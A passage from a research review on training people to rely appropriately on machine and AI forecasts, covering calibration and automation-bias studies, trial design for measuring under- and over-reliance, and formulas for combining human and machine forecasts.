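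In both cases, people may only have learned to be less confident, which helps anyone who starts out overconfident, rather than learning when to be confident. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, could distinguish between these two explanations because their participants were overconfident on one task and underconfident on another.

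In one study, 70 Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. One exercise offers a choice between two bets. The first pays $1,000 if your answer is right, and the second pays $1,000 with a probability equal to your stated confidence. Someone who claims to be 90% sure but prefers the second bet should state a lower confidence. The analysts also practised assuming that their answer was wrong and looking for reasons why, and they took a series of tests with feedback.

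Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger. They also gave 20 ranges for city populations, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure. After the course, their overconfidence about the ranges fell sharply (d = 1.17), but their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions got worse (d = 0.37).

The average bias across both tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but opposite errors on the two tasks cancelled out in that final average. The paper's other averages imply that the analysts were still overconfident by about 14 points or more about the ranges and underconfident by about 12 points or more on the true-or-false questions. Under-reliance and over-reliance can cancel out in an average in the same way.

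Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered confidence in general. Analysts who improved more on one task didn't improve more on the other. The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking a similar test twice. Most analysts took the second test within five days of the course.

Lower confidence could also harm these analysts' real work. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 intelligence forecasts that found analysts were underconfident. A programme should therefore check whether its forecasters are overconfident or underconfident before it buys a calibration course.

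Two older studies give further reasons for caution. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found that the benefits of calibration training did not always carry over to other tasks. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that feedback on people's own performance reduced overconfidence, but that discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, responds to a different kind of training. Selective reliance is closer to discrimination, because it depends on telling the machine's good forecasts from its bad ones.

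### Learning from a machine's stated certainty

Seeing a machine's probability estimates might teach people to make better estimates themselves. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that tested this with 300 people recruited online. Participants judged the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was cancerous. This isn't forecasting, because experts had already classified every cell.

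Participants first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's answer after each. Finally, they judged new cells alone, with no feedback. The AI was about 94% accurate, and each group of 100 people saw its answers in a different form:

- cautious probabilities, which were less certain than the AI's accuracy justified
- well-calibrated probabilities, which were close to 0% or 100% for most cells
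- plain labels saying whether the cell was cancerous

Calibration error, which is one part of the Brier score, fell from about 0.06 to 0.04 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and barely changed in the other two groups. SAGE's version of the Brier score adds the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles the improvement to about 0.04 points.

Participants were right about 70% of the time at the start but often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%. A well-calibrated AI with 94% accuracy has to give extreme probabilities for most cells, so its answers gave participants no reason to make their own less extreme. The cautious AI's probabilities were closer to what participants' own accuracy justified.

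People in that group did not learn which cells were harder to judge. Classification accuracy rose slightly in all three groups, by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for each person's general tendency to be too certain or too uncertain, judgments in the cautious group had become only slightly more informative, and no more so than in the other groups.

Like the analysts' course, the cautious display therefore lowered certainty overall. It would probably make an underconfident person more underconfident. The final test came in the same session, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts even a day. The experiment also didn't measure reliance, because participants took the final test without the AI.

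### Practice on the hard cases

Some trainings aim to change reliance directly. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, tested whether people learn to use an algorithm where they need it and ignore it elsewhere. Participants watched moving dots and judged whether they were drifting left or right. They were right about 95% of the time on easy displays and about 52% on hard ones, barely better than guessing. The instructions included the algorithm's accuracy, which was 70% on both, so the best policy was to use it on every hard display and no easy ones.

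In the second experiment, 162 students could get the algorithm's answer by waiting one second. Some had practised only on 80 easy displays, and others had also practised on 80 hard ones, with feedback after each. In the test, those who had practised on hard displays asked for help on 40% of the hard displays, compared with 30% for the others. Both groups asked for help on 8% of easy displays. The extra practice therefore reduced under-reliance without adding to over-reliance, which few other trainings have achieved.

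The gain in accuracy was small. The algorithm was right 70% of the time and people's guesses about 52% of the time, so ten more requests per hundred hard displays add about two correct answers. People in both groups still tried to judge most of the hard displays themselves. Liang and colleagues suggest that some wanted to improve their own skill or compete with the algorithm.

Showing people a summary of their own accuracy after each block of displays had no overall effect on how often they asked for help. But among students who had practised only on easy displays, those who saw the summaries asked less often (15% against 24%). The researchers suggest that these students used the summaries to track their own progress rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm.

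In the third experiment, with 65 students, the summaries also showed the algorithm's accuracy, and half the students received a hint to use it on hard displays. The hint made no significant difference to how often students asked for help on those displays (56% with the hint, 47% without). Both figures are higher than the 40% in the second experiment, which fits the paper's argument that comparing accuracies encourages people to use the algorithm. But everyone saw the comparison, and the researchers had also introduced a bonus that was hard to earn without the algorithm, which alone could explain the increase. Requests on easy displays were also higher (17% with the hint, 11% without), and some students may have been checking whether the algorithm worked.

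In Liang and colleagues' study, early mistakes by the algorithm didn't put people off using it later. The researchers attribute this to the instructions, which had told everyone to expect the algorithm to be wrong 30% of the time. Before people see the machine make a mistake, a forecasting programme can likewise tell them how often a good forecaster's 70% forecasts fail.

The main result would be harder to carry over to forecasting. Anyone could see which displays were hard, and the right answers were available immediately during practice. In SAGE, even the researchers struggled to tell which questions suited the machine. A training programme could have forecasters practise on closed questions and show them their scores by topic, but this would help only if their weak topics stayed the same.

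### Practice with a machine that fails

Seeing a machine fail affects people more than being told that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During an hour of practice, half the students also saw it miss two of ten faults, while it worked perfectly for the rest.

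In the test that followed, the aid missed a fault for the first time after nine correct alarms. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in practice. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the second had from practice. The study had usable data from only 23 participants, so the exact percentages are very uncertain.

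The lesson applied only to the kind of failure that the students had seen. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time, and 74% of all students carried out the wrong repair. Those who had seen missed alarms did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid gave no alarm.

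Checking the information didn't always keep students from carrying out the wrong repair. A fifth of those who did so had looked at everything they needed to tell that the diagnosis was wrong.

A forecasting course based on these results would show people each way the machine fails. Someone who has seen a forecast go wrong because of outdated data may not think to check whether a language model has copied a market price. Questions whose outcomes are already known would make good examples because people would not have to wait months to learn that the machine was wrong.

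Such practice could also make people trust an aid too little. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that bad experiences with an aid have stronger effects than good ones. Bahner and colleagues counted how often people followed a wrong diagnosis but not how often they rejected a right one, so their results can't show whether under-reliance increased. In the spacecraft task, extra checking took only a few mouse clicks. A forecaster who becomes suspicious may, instead of checking more, give every machine forecast less weight, as people did in the business-school experiment after watching a model make errors.

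The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The 74% shows that they cannot eliminate it, but the fall from 80% to 18% suggests that practice can prevent some errors, at least until the machine's first real failure.

### Lessons about how AI works

Brief lessons about AI take less time than practice, and their results are mixed. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned students in their last year of high school to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. They adopted the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time. The text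 didn't significantly reduce this over-reliance, but it increased under-reliance by leading students to ignore more of the correct suggestions.

A longer lesson with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. The pupils practised judging prompts and answers on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information.

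| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were modestly better.

The workshop seems to have made pupils more selective, since they rejected many more poor prompts and only a few more good ones. But the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.228), so the workshop may instead have made pupils more suspicious of every suggestion. The pupils' better judgment of the answers is stronger evidence of selectivity. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test, so the groups may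 have differed from the start.

Whether such a lesson helps also depends on how often the machine is wrong. The workshop pupils accepted 15.2 percentage points fewer poor prompts and 4.8 points fewer good ones. If these effects are real and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the lesson does more good than harm only when more than 24% of the machine's suggestions are poor. If 50 of 100 suggestions are poor, it prevents 7.6 mistakes and causes 2.4. If only ten are poor, it prevents 1.5 and causes 4.3. Both of these studies used bad suggestions half the time, so their results could make a lesson that teaches suspicion look more useful than it would be with an accurate machine.

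General warnings have not helped people even when the AI's advice was getting worse. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, published by the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. People classified images with advice from an AI, and the researchers gradually reduced the quality of that advice. Urging people to be sceptical didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

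Lessons that teach people where to be careful look more promising. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, the average intention to ask risky questions was about 2.4 after the animation and 2.7 after the images, compared with 3.1 in the control group. Intention to ask low-risk questions didn't change. The study measured only intentions, and people may act differently when worried about their health. The lesson also sorted questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do, whereas a forecaster has to judge how likely the machine is to be wrong.

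Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's list of an algorithm's inputs was also specific, and it reduced people's errors in predicting demand. Forecasters can use such a list without waiting for the question to close, but they need a new one whenever the algorithm's inputs change.

The table compares the trainings by what changed, whether the opposite error grew, and when the researchers tested people.

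| Training | Length | Main change | Opposite error | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAMPS KNOW (Chang and colleagues) | Under 1 hour | Accuracy up 6–12% | Reliance not measured | Throughout nine-month seasons |
| Calibration app (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Under 30 minutes | Modest gains in calibration and accuracy | Reliance not measured | Over 11 weeks |
| Calibration course (Kelly and Mandel) | 3–4 hours | Much less overconfidence about ranges | More underconfidence on true-or-false questions | Mostly within 5 days |
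| Cautious AI probabilities (*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*) | 100 images | Calibration error down from 0.06 to 0.04 | Likely to worsen underconfidence | Same session |
| Practice on hard displays (Liang and colleagues) | 80 extra displays | Requests for help on hard displays up from 30% to 40% | No increase on easy displays | Same session |
| Practice with missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | About 1 hour | Failure to notice the first missed alarm down from 80% to 18% | Rejection of good advice not measured | Same session |
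| Text about ChatGPT (Puppart and Aru) | One short text | No significant drop in following wrong advice | Students ignored more correct advice | Short term only |
| AI workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | 2 hours | Use of poor prompts down from 67% to 52% | Use of good prompts down from 79% to 74%, not significant | Two days later |

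## How to test whether a training reduces either error

Most tests of short trainings measured accuracy but not reliance, or counted only one of the two reliance errors. A forecasting programme can learn more if it varies the training and the machine forecast separately and decides before the trial which machine forecasts people should follow.

### Crossing the training with the machine forecast

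The programme randomly assigns forecasters to training or no training, and hides the machine forecast on half of the questions. These are invented average Brier scores (lower is better):

| | Machine hidden | Machine shown | Gain from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Training | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Gain from training | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

As in the suggested reanalysis of SAGE, the gain of 0.04 without a machine forecast reflects better forecasting in general. The additional gain of 0.03 with a machine forecast, which statisticians call the interaction, is the evidence that trained people use the machine better. If a trial always showed the machine forecast, researchers would see only the total gain of 0.07 and couldn't separate these two parts.

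People can be good at answering questions but bad at using an AI's help, or the other way around. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with AI help, and their skill at answering did not predict their skill at using the AI.

The interaction can also mislead, because better forecasters gain less from seeing a machine's forecast, even if they give it the same weight. In the earlier example, training cut the user's own typical error from 12 shillings to 10 but left the weight on the machine's forecast at 0.2. Seeing that forecast then lowers the average squared error of untrained people by 48 (from 144 to 96) and that of trained people by only 32 (from 100 to 68). A reader could wrongly conclude that the trained group uses the machine worse.

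To avoid this, the programme can teach everyone probability but teach only one group about the machine. The other group gets an equally long lesson on something unrelated. Both groups should then forecast about equally well alone, which can be checked on the questions with no machine forecast. Testing whether the whole course is worth buying requires a third group that gets neither part.

The programme should hide the machine's forecast on a random half of each forecaster's questions, rather than hide it from some forecasters entirely, so that it can compare each person's forecasts with and without the machine's. In the last 12 rounds of their experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri similarly varied the available advice within groups of four rounds and shuffled the order, so practice and tiredness should affect each kind of advice about equally. The programme should also assign the questions, because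 trained people might otherwise choose different ones from untrained people.

Hiding a machine forecast is harder now than it was in 2019, because anyone can ask a chatbot for one. The programme should ask forecasters whether they consulted a chatbot, and keep them from reading comments that quote the hidden forecast.

### Asking for a forecast first

On most questions, forecasters should record their own forecast, then see the machine's, and then give a final answer. This order is now standard. People gave their own answers first in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

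Asking forecasters to record their own forecast before they see the automated one can change the behaviour that the programme wants to measure. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI system's assessment immediately, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded a diagnosis first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis when it disagreed. The sample is small, but these were experts doing their usual work. Among the earlier experiments with lay people that Fogliato and colleagues summarise, one found slightly better accuracy, one found no difference, and one found less reliance on wrong advice.

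To measure the effect of answering before seeing the machine forecast, a programme can show that forecast immediately on a random fifth of the questions that include one. If training improves final forecasts only when people have to answer first, it may not help in normal use. Forecasters should also give a second answer when the machine forecast is hidden, because a second look could improve their forecast without any advice.

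### Deciding in advance what the machine deserves

Whether someone has made either reliance error depends on what they could know at the time, not on the outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with two identical loan applications that get the same advice from an AI system. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so judging by outcomes would make following the advice right in one case and wrong in the other.

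In a forecasting trial, judging by outcomes would also hide most of what people had learned. Suppose the machine's typical error is 8 and the forecaster's is 10 on 60 sound questions, and these figures are swapped on 40 weak ones. If the errors are unrelated and follow bell curves, the machine comes closer to the truth on 57% of the sound questions and 43% of the weak ones. Suppose also that a trained forecaster follows the machine on 70% of the sound questions and 30% of the weak ones, a gap of 40 points. If the questions are instead grouped by outcome, the forecaster follows the machine on 56.6% of those where it came closer and 51.2% of the rest, a gap of about 5 points.

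Two people who aren't taking part in the programme should therefore mark each machine forecast as sound or weak before anyone uses it. They should use only information that forecasters could also find that day. They can mark a forecast as weak if its data is out of date, if it uses a substitute for the official source, or if its inputs leave out a new tax or rule. The question's topic is not enough to judge a forecast by, because SAGE's researchers found no features that clearly separated the questions the machine forecast well from those it forecast badly.

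The trial needs enough weak forecasts to measure over-reliance, and they should be forecasts the machine actually produced. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used visual puzzles and fixed the AI's accuracy at 60% by choosing which puzzles to include, without altering its answers. Nobody knows in advance which forecasts of future events will be right, so the programme has to choose questions by looking for flaws in the machine's forecasts. Once the outcomes are known, it should check whether the forecasts marked weak were less accurate, on average, than the others.

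Marking forecasts in advance also lets the programme count reliance errors as soon as people have answered, so only the accuracy results have to wait for the outcomes. Some forecasters will have private information that justifies ignoring a sound forecast, but random assignment should make such cases about equally common in both groups.

### Why the two errors need separate counts

Suppose the machine deserves to be followed on 60 of 100 questions. Before training, a person follows it on 30 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40. Here, following means moving more than halfway toward the machine's forecast. The table compares two possible effects of training:

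| | Followed, of 60 sound | Followed, of 40 weak | Under-reliance errors | Over-reliance errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Higher average trust | 48 | 32 | 12 | 32 | 44 |
| More selective reliance | 42 | 12 | 18 | 12 | 30 |

A training that only raises average trust increases over-reliance errors from 20 to 32, even though it cuts total errors from 50 to 44 and so looks like a modest success. The person still can't tell sound forecasts from weak ones, since they follow 80% of each. After the selective training, they follow 70% of the sound forecasts and 30% of the weak ones. The gap between these two rates is the simplest measure of selective reliance.

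Eight of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement would rise from 50 questions to 80 after one training and to 54 after the other, so we can't tell from agreement alone whether people became more selective.

As with the workshop for French pupils, the total number of errors also depends on how many of the forecasts are weak. If 90 of the 100 forecasts were sound, the same error rates would result in 26 errors after the training that raised average trust and 30 after the selective training. A trial can include extra weak forecasts to measure over-reliance precisely, but the programme should then weight the two error rates by how common sound and weak forecasts are in its normal work.

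Experiments have found trade-offs between the two errors. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), giving people a second opinion on an AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier methods that reduced over-reliance without making people's reliance more appropriate overall.

### Wrong weighting and failure to discriminate

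Counting reliance errors treats them all as equally harmful. Following a machine whose typical forecast error is 10.5 when your own is 10 does almost no harm, but following one whose error is 30 does a lot. In the simulations of *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), over-reliance on hard tasks was more common with a poor AI than with a good one (0.280 against 0.119), but reliance errors did more harm with the good one (0.441 against 0.167).

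Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure the damage in lost score. They assume that a person has their own answer and the AI's, and must choose one. Their method compares four scores:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always using one's own answer or always using the AI's.
- The benchmark is the best score anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers on each question, given the information available.
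- The constrained benchmark is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does, but on the best possible questions.
- The last is the person's actual score.

Reliance loss is the score lost by following the AI too often or too rarely, and equals the benchmark minus the constrained benchmark. Discrimination loss is the score lost by following it on the wrong questions, and equals the constrained benchmark minus the actual score. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the benchmark minus the baseline, which is the most that choosing well could add to the score.

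In the example with 60 sound forecasts, suppose each right choice scores one point and a perfect judge could identify every weak forecast. The benchmark is then 100, and the baseline, the score from always following the machine, is 60. Before training, the person followed the machine 50 times. At that rate, the highest possible score was 90, from following 50 sound forecasts and rejecting all 40 weak ones.

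| | Constrained benchmark | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Higher average trust | 80 | 56 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| More selective reliance | 94 | 70 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Measured this way, raising average trust doubled the reliance loss. Discrimination loss fell by the same amount after both trainings, even though only one taught people to tell sound forecasts from weak ones. Someone who follows the machine on most questions has fewer chances to override it on the wrong ones, and someone who always follows it has no discrimination loss. A programme should therefore also report the gap between how often people follow sound forecasts and how often they follow weak ones.

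Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse three experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. People did follow the AI too often, but this caused little of their loss (reliance loss). Most came from following it on the wrong questions (discrimination loss), so training people to trust the AI less would not have fixed the main problem. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, asking people for their own answers first lowered reliance loss but slightly raised discrimination loss.

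In the third, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better at it that choosing perfectly when to follow it would hardly have beaten always following it. Organisers should check past data for this problem before a programme starts, because lessons in selective reliance can't help much when the benchmark is barely above the baseline.

The method doesn't directly fit forecasters who mix two forecasts, as its developers acknowledge, but a similar calculation works for weights. In the earlier example, the machine's typical error is 4 on half the questions and 12 on the rest, while the person's is always 10. Someone who gives the machine a weight of 0.2 on every question has an average squared error of 67.2. The best single weight would reduce this to 44.4, and adapting the weight to the question would reduce it to 36.4. The wrong overall weight adds 22.8 to the average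 squared error, and failing to adapt the weight adds 8.0.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much useful information one source adds to another's decisions. A programme could use this approach by building two models to predict outcomes, one from people's final forecasts alone and one from those forecasts and the machine's. If the second model predicts much better on new questions, forecasters have left useful information in the machine's forecasts unused. If the training works, trained forecasters should leave less of that information unused than untrained ones.

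### How many people the trial needs

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, according to *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). If d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and each group has n people, the standard error of d is about √(2/n). Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) gives

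n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

An effect as large as the 0.56 reported for SAGE's course needs about 50 people per group. An effect of 0.2 needs 392.

The interaction needs more people because it is a difference between two differences. With four separate groups of n people, its standard error is √(4/n), so detecting an interaction of size d takes about 31.4/d² people per group. For an interaction of 0.2, that is 784 per group, or 3,136 in all. The research-methods blog Data Colada gives a similar rule. If a trial with two groups of 50 is large enough to detect an effect, it takes 400 people in all to show with equal power that the effect disappears under another condition, and 800 to show that it shrinks by 70%.

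Few programmes have 3,000 forecasters, which is the main reason to hide the machine's forecast on some of each person's questions. Each training group then needs about 31.4 × (1 − ρ)/d² people, where ρ is the correlation between a person's average scores with and without the machine, and d is the size of the interaction. For an interaction of 0.2, that is 392 people per group if ρ is 0.5, and 157 if ρ is 0.8. The correlation rises when each person answers more questions of both kinds, because luck then has less effect on the averages. Two groups of 157 make a trial of about 310 people, close to the average of 309 in the review by Raees and Papangelis, though 20 of its 22 experiments used mostly lay people.

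Small trials also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* gives an example in which a study has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction. When such a study finds a significant result, its estimate is on average more than three times the true effect. Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people per group. In their puzzle experiment, people corrected 16% to 38% of the AI's mistakes, depending on how the AI presented its answer, and even this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

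To show that people learned to use the machine, the programme has to test whether the effect of training when the machine is shown differs significantly from the effect when it is hidden. Data Colada warns against the common shortcut of inferring this learning just because the first effect is significant and the second is not. Effects of 0.30 and 0.20 could fall on either side of the threshold for significance without differing significantly from each other.

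### How the trial can still mislead

Trained people may simply work harder, for example by updating their forecasts more often. To limit this, the programme can score everyone on one forecast per question, made on a set day, and record how long each forecast took. If trained people take longer only when they can see the machine forecast, the interaction between training and seeing that forecast may reflect extra checking. This checking could be a real benefit of the course, but the programme should measure how much time it takes.

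If the weakest tenth of the trained group drops out and scores follow a bell curve, the group's average improves by about 0.2 standard deviations even if nobody learned anything. Researchers should count everyone in their assigned group, including people who never finish the course, and try to get final forecasts from those who quit. They should also have everyone answer some questions before the training, so that they can check whether the people who left were weaker. Anyone who removes careless forecasters during the trial should not know who took the course.

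Recruiting more people can't make up for having too few resolved questions. Suppose the effect of training varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten weak questions, the average effect has a standard error of at least 0.09, however many people answer them. Detecting an average effect of 0.2 takes at least 18 such questions. SAGE's questions stayed open for up to eight months, and in the early months Benjamin and colleagues had too few results even to compare their own models reliably. Questions that close within a few weeks are better for a trial.

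SAGE's team also replaced its main model during the season. If the model improves halfway through a trial, comparing forecasts before and after training will mix the effect of the training with that of the better model. The programme should keep one version throughout if it can. Otherwise, both groups should get each new version on the same day, and the two markers will have to judge its forecasts afresh.

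## Changing the display or the combining rule instead of the person

The strongest objection to training is that a programme may not need it. If people give machine forecasts the wrong weight, the programme can collect their own forecasts and combine them with the machine's using a formula, or it can change what they see on the page. A formula applies the same rule to every question, regardless of the machine's latest result, and takes none of the forecasters' time. Both changes also work for people who would skip a course or forget it.

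### SAGE's formula

SAGE showed users a machine forecast and also combined their forecasts with the machine's by formula. Benjamin and colleagues describe the version that scored best in 2019. It used the most recent 40% of the human forecasts on a question and gave less weight to the older ones. It gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often in small steps or wrote longer explanations. It then added the machine forecast, which counted as much as eight forecasters of average skill on questions with a data series and as much as four on other questions, where the models were simpler.

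If N people of average skill have current forecasts on a data-series question, the machine gets 8/(N + 8) of the total weight. That is 0.8 with two people, 0.5 with eight and 0.17 with forty. SAGE's earlier rule gave the machine a fixed fraction of the crowd's weight. If that fraction was a quarter, the machine got 0.2 of the total however many people had answered.

The gains were modest, and no single stage produced a statistically significant one. On questions covered by the team's strongest model, the combined forecasts of people who could see a machine forecast had Brier scores 6% better than those of people who couldn't. Adding the machine forecast by formula improved scores by 2 to 3%.

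The 6% improvement in the combined forecast is surprising, because seeing the machine forecast barely changed the average user's accuracy. It may be due to chance. But skilled users seem to have gained the most, and the formula gave them more weight, so the combined forecast could improve even if the average user's did not.

SAGE's best combined forecast scored 0.3065, about 10% better than the separate control group's best, 0.3398. Benjamin and colleagues traced this advantage step by step. Applying SAGE's method of combining human forecasts to the control group produced 31% of it, adding SAGE's own users produced another 66%, and including machine forecasts in the formula produced only the last 3%. The display may not have contributed to the 66%, because adding SAGE's users also doubled the number of people.

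The machine may have added so little because so many people were forecasting. By the closing date of an average question, the most recent 40% of forecasts numbered about 150. The machine's weight was then only about 5%, or somewhat more once older forecasts were discounted.

Showing people the machine forecast and then combining it with theirs by formula can also count it twice. If people have moved 14% of the way toward it and the formula gives it a weight of 0.2, its total weight is 1 − 0.86 × 0.8 = 0.31. A programme can avoid this by using the forecasts people made before they saw the machine's, or by choosing the formula's weight from the record of their final forecasts.

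### When human forecasts are scarce

Combining human and machine forecasts by formula helps more when a programme has too few people for its questions. Benjamin and colleagues simulated this shortage by deleting random groups of users and recalculating the combined forecast from the rest, with and without the machine forecasts. As they deleted more users, the human-only forecast got worse, but including the machine forecasts prevented much of that decline.

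An invented example shows why. Each person's typical error is 10 shillings, which combines an error of 6 that everyone shares, including the machine, with a personal error of 8 (the squares add: 36 + 64 = 100). Averaging reduces only the personal part. The machine is as accurate as the average of eight people, which is what the formula assumes.

| People | Weight on the machine | Typical error, people alone | Typical error with the machine |
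|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.17 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 10.0 | 6.6 |

Adding the machine's forecast barely improves the combined forecast of forty people but greatly improves that of one or two, provided the machine is as accurate as the formula assumes. If it is only as accurate as one person, adding it to two people's forecasts raises the typical error from 8.2 to 8.8.

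The simulation covered only questions with a machine forecast. A programme that takes on many more questions will also have to answer some without good data, and Benjamin and colleagues leave open how large the benefit would be.

A programme can also save effort by choosing whose forecasts to use. In another of the team's simulations, deleting a random 38% of the forecasts raised the Brier score only from 0.397 to 0.402. Regularly dropping the least accurate forecasters removed about as many forecasts and lowered the score to 0.376. When the team also capped the number of forecasts on popular questions, the score was 0.375 with only 38% of the forecasts remaining.

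### Learning the weights from past questions

SAGE's team chose the first weights by testing them on earlier data. Their more complex formulas mostly did worse, partly because too few questions had closed early in the season to fit them well.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested a learned formula for combining forecasts on 4,974 closed questions. Each question already had a forecast from a prediction market, a forecasting crowd or a statistical model. The formula combined this with forecasts from four openly available language models, which could neither search the news nor see the existing forecast. The best of these models had a Brier score 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts after routine correction for bias. The formula still improved on the corrected forecasts by 3.35% (95% interval: 1.8% to 4.9%), because the models' disagreements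 contained some information about the errors.

The formula gives no weight to the language models until 150 questions have closed. It then estimates one set of weights from all past questions and another from those with the same source, such as a particular market. The source-specific set counts for half once 50 of that source's questions have closed, and for more after that.

On 1,173 later questions, the gain was about as large but no longer statistically significant. The models also made their forecasts after the events. The researchers used only questions dated at least a month after each model's training data ended, but they can't rule out that a model had learned some outcomes.

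The language models added about half as much value when they could see the existing forecast first. The same may be true of people who see a machine forecast before making their own.

### Letting people adjust the forecast

Some changes to the display leave the final decision with the forecaster. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts slightly. In their first study, 288 people predicted 20 students' percentile ranks on a maths test, knowing that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20.

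The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a second study, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it, respectively. In both studies, people who could make adjustments were more accurate, because more of them used the model.

Letting people move the model's forecast by at most 2 percentiles works much like a formula for combining their forecast with the model's. In the first study, people who forecast without seeing the model's numbers differed from them by about 19 percentiles. Someone who differs by that much but can move the model's forecast by only 2 has to give the model a weight of about 0.9.

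Another group in the first study saw each model forecast before answering and could use it as they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8 percentiles on average, which suggests a weight of roughly 0.56. Showing the model's forecast first may therefore be enough to reduce under-reliance, though the researchers suspect that people anchored on it.

These studies can't show what happens to over-reliance, because the model usually forecast better than people did, so using it more was nearly always right. A tight limit on adjustments would have stopped a SAGE user from correcting the forecast of Iraqi oil production that was based on the wrong data. The gain may also be smaller where people can already combine their own forecast with the model's, and SAGE users who could adjust the model hardly ever did.

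### Stating the machine's accuracy

A programme can also show the machine's past accuracy next to its forecast. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Stating the accuracy made people use advice from every source more, and they used the more accurate sources most. Without this information, people expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't use their advice more.

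An accuracy label should therefore reduce under-reliance on a good machine, but it could also increase over-reliance on a poor one, since it raised the use of all sources. As the Osaka experiment suggests, the label should also show the forecaster's own record. Even then, the label gives only an average, so it can't show when today's forecast uses old data.

### Explanations or probabilities

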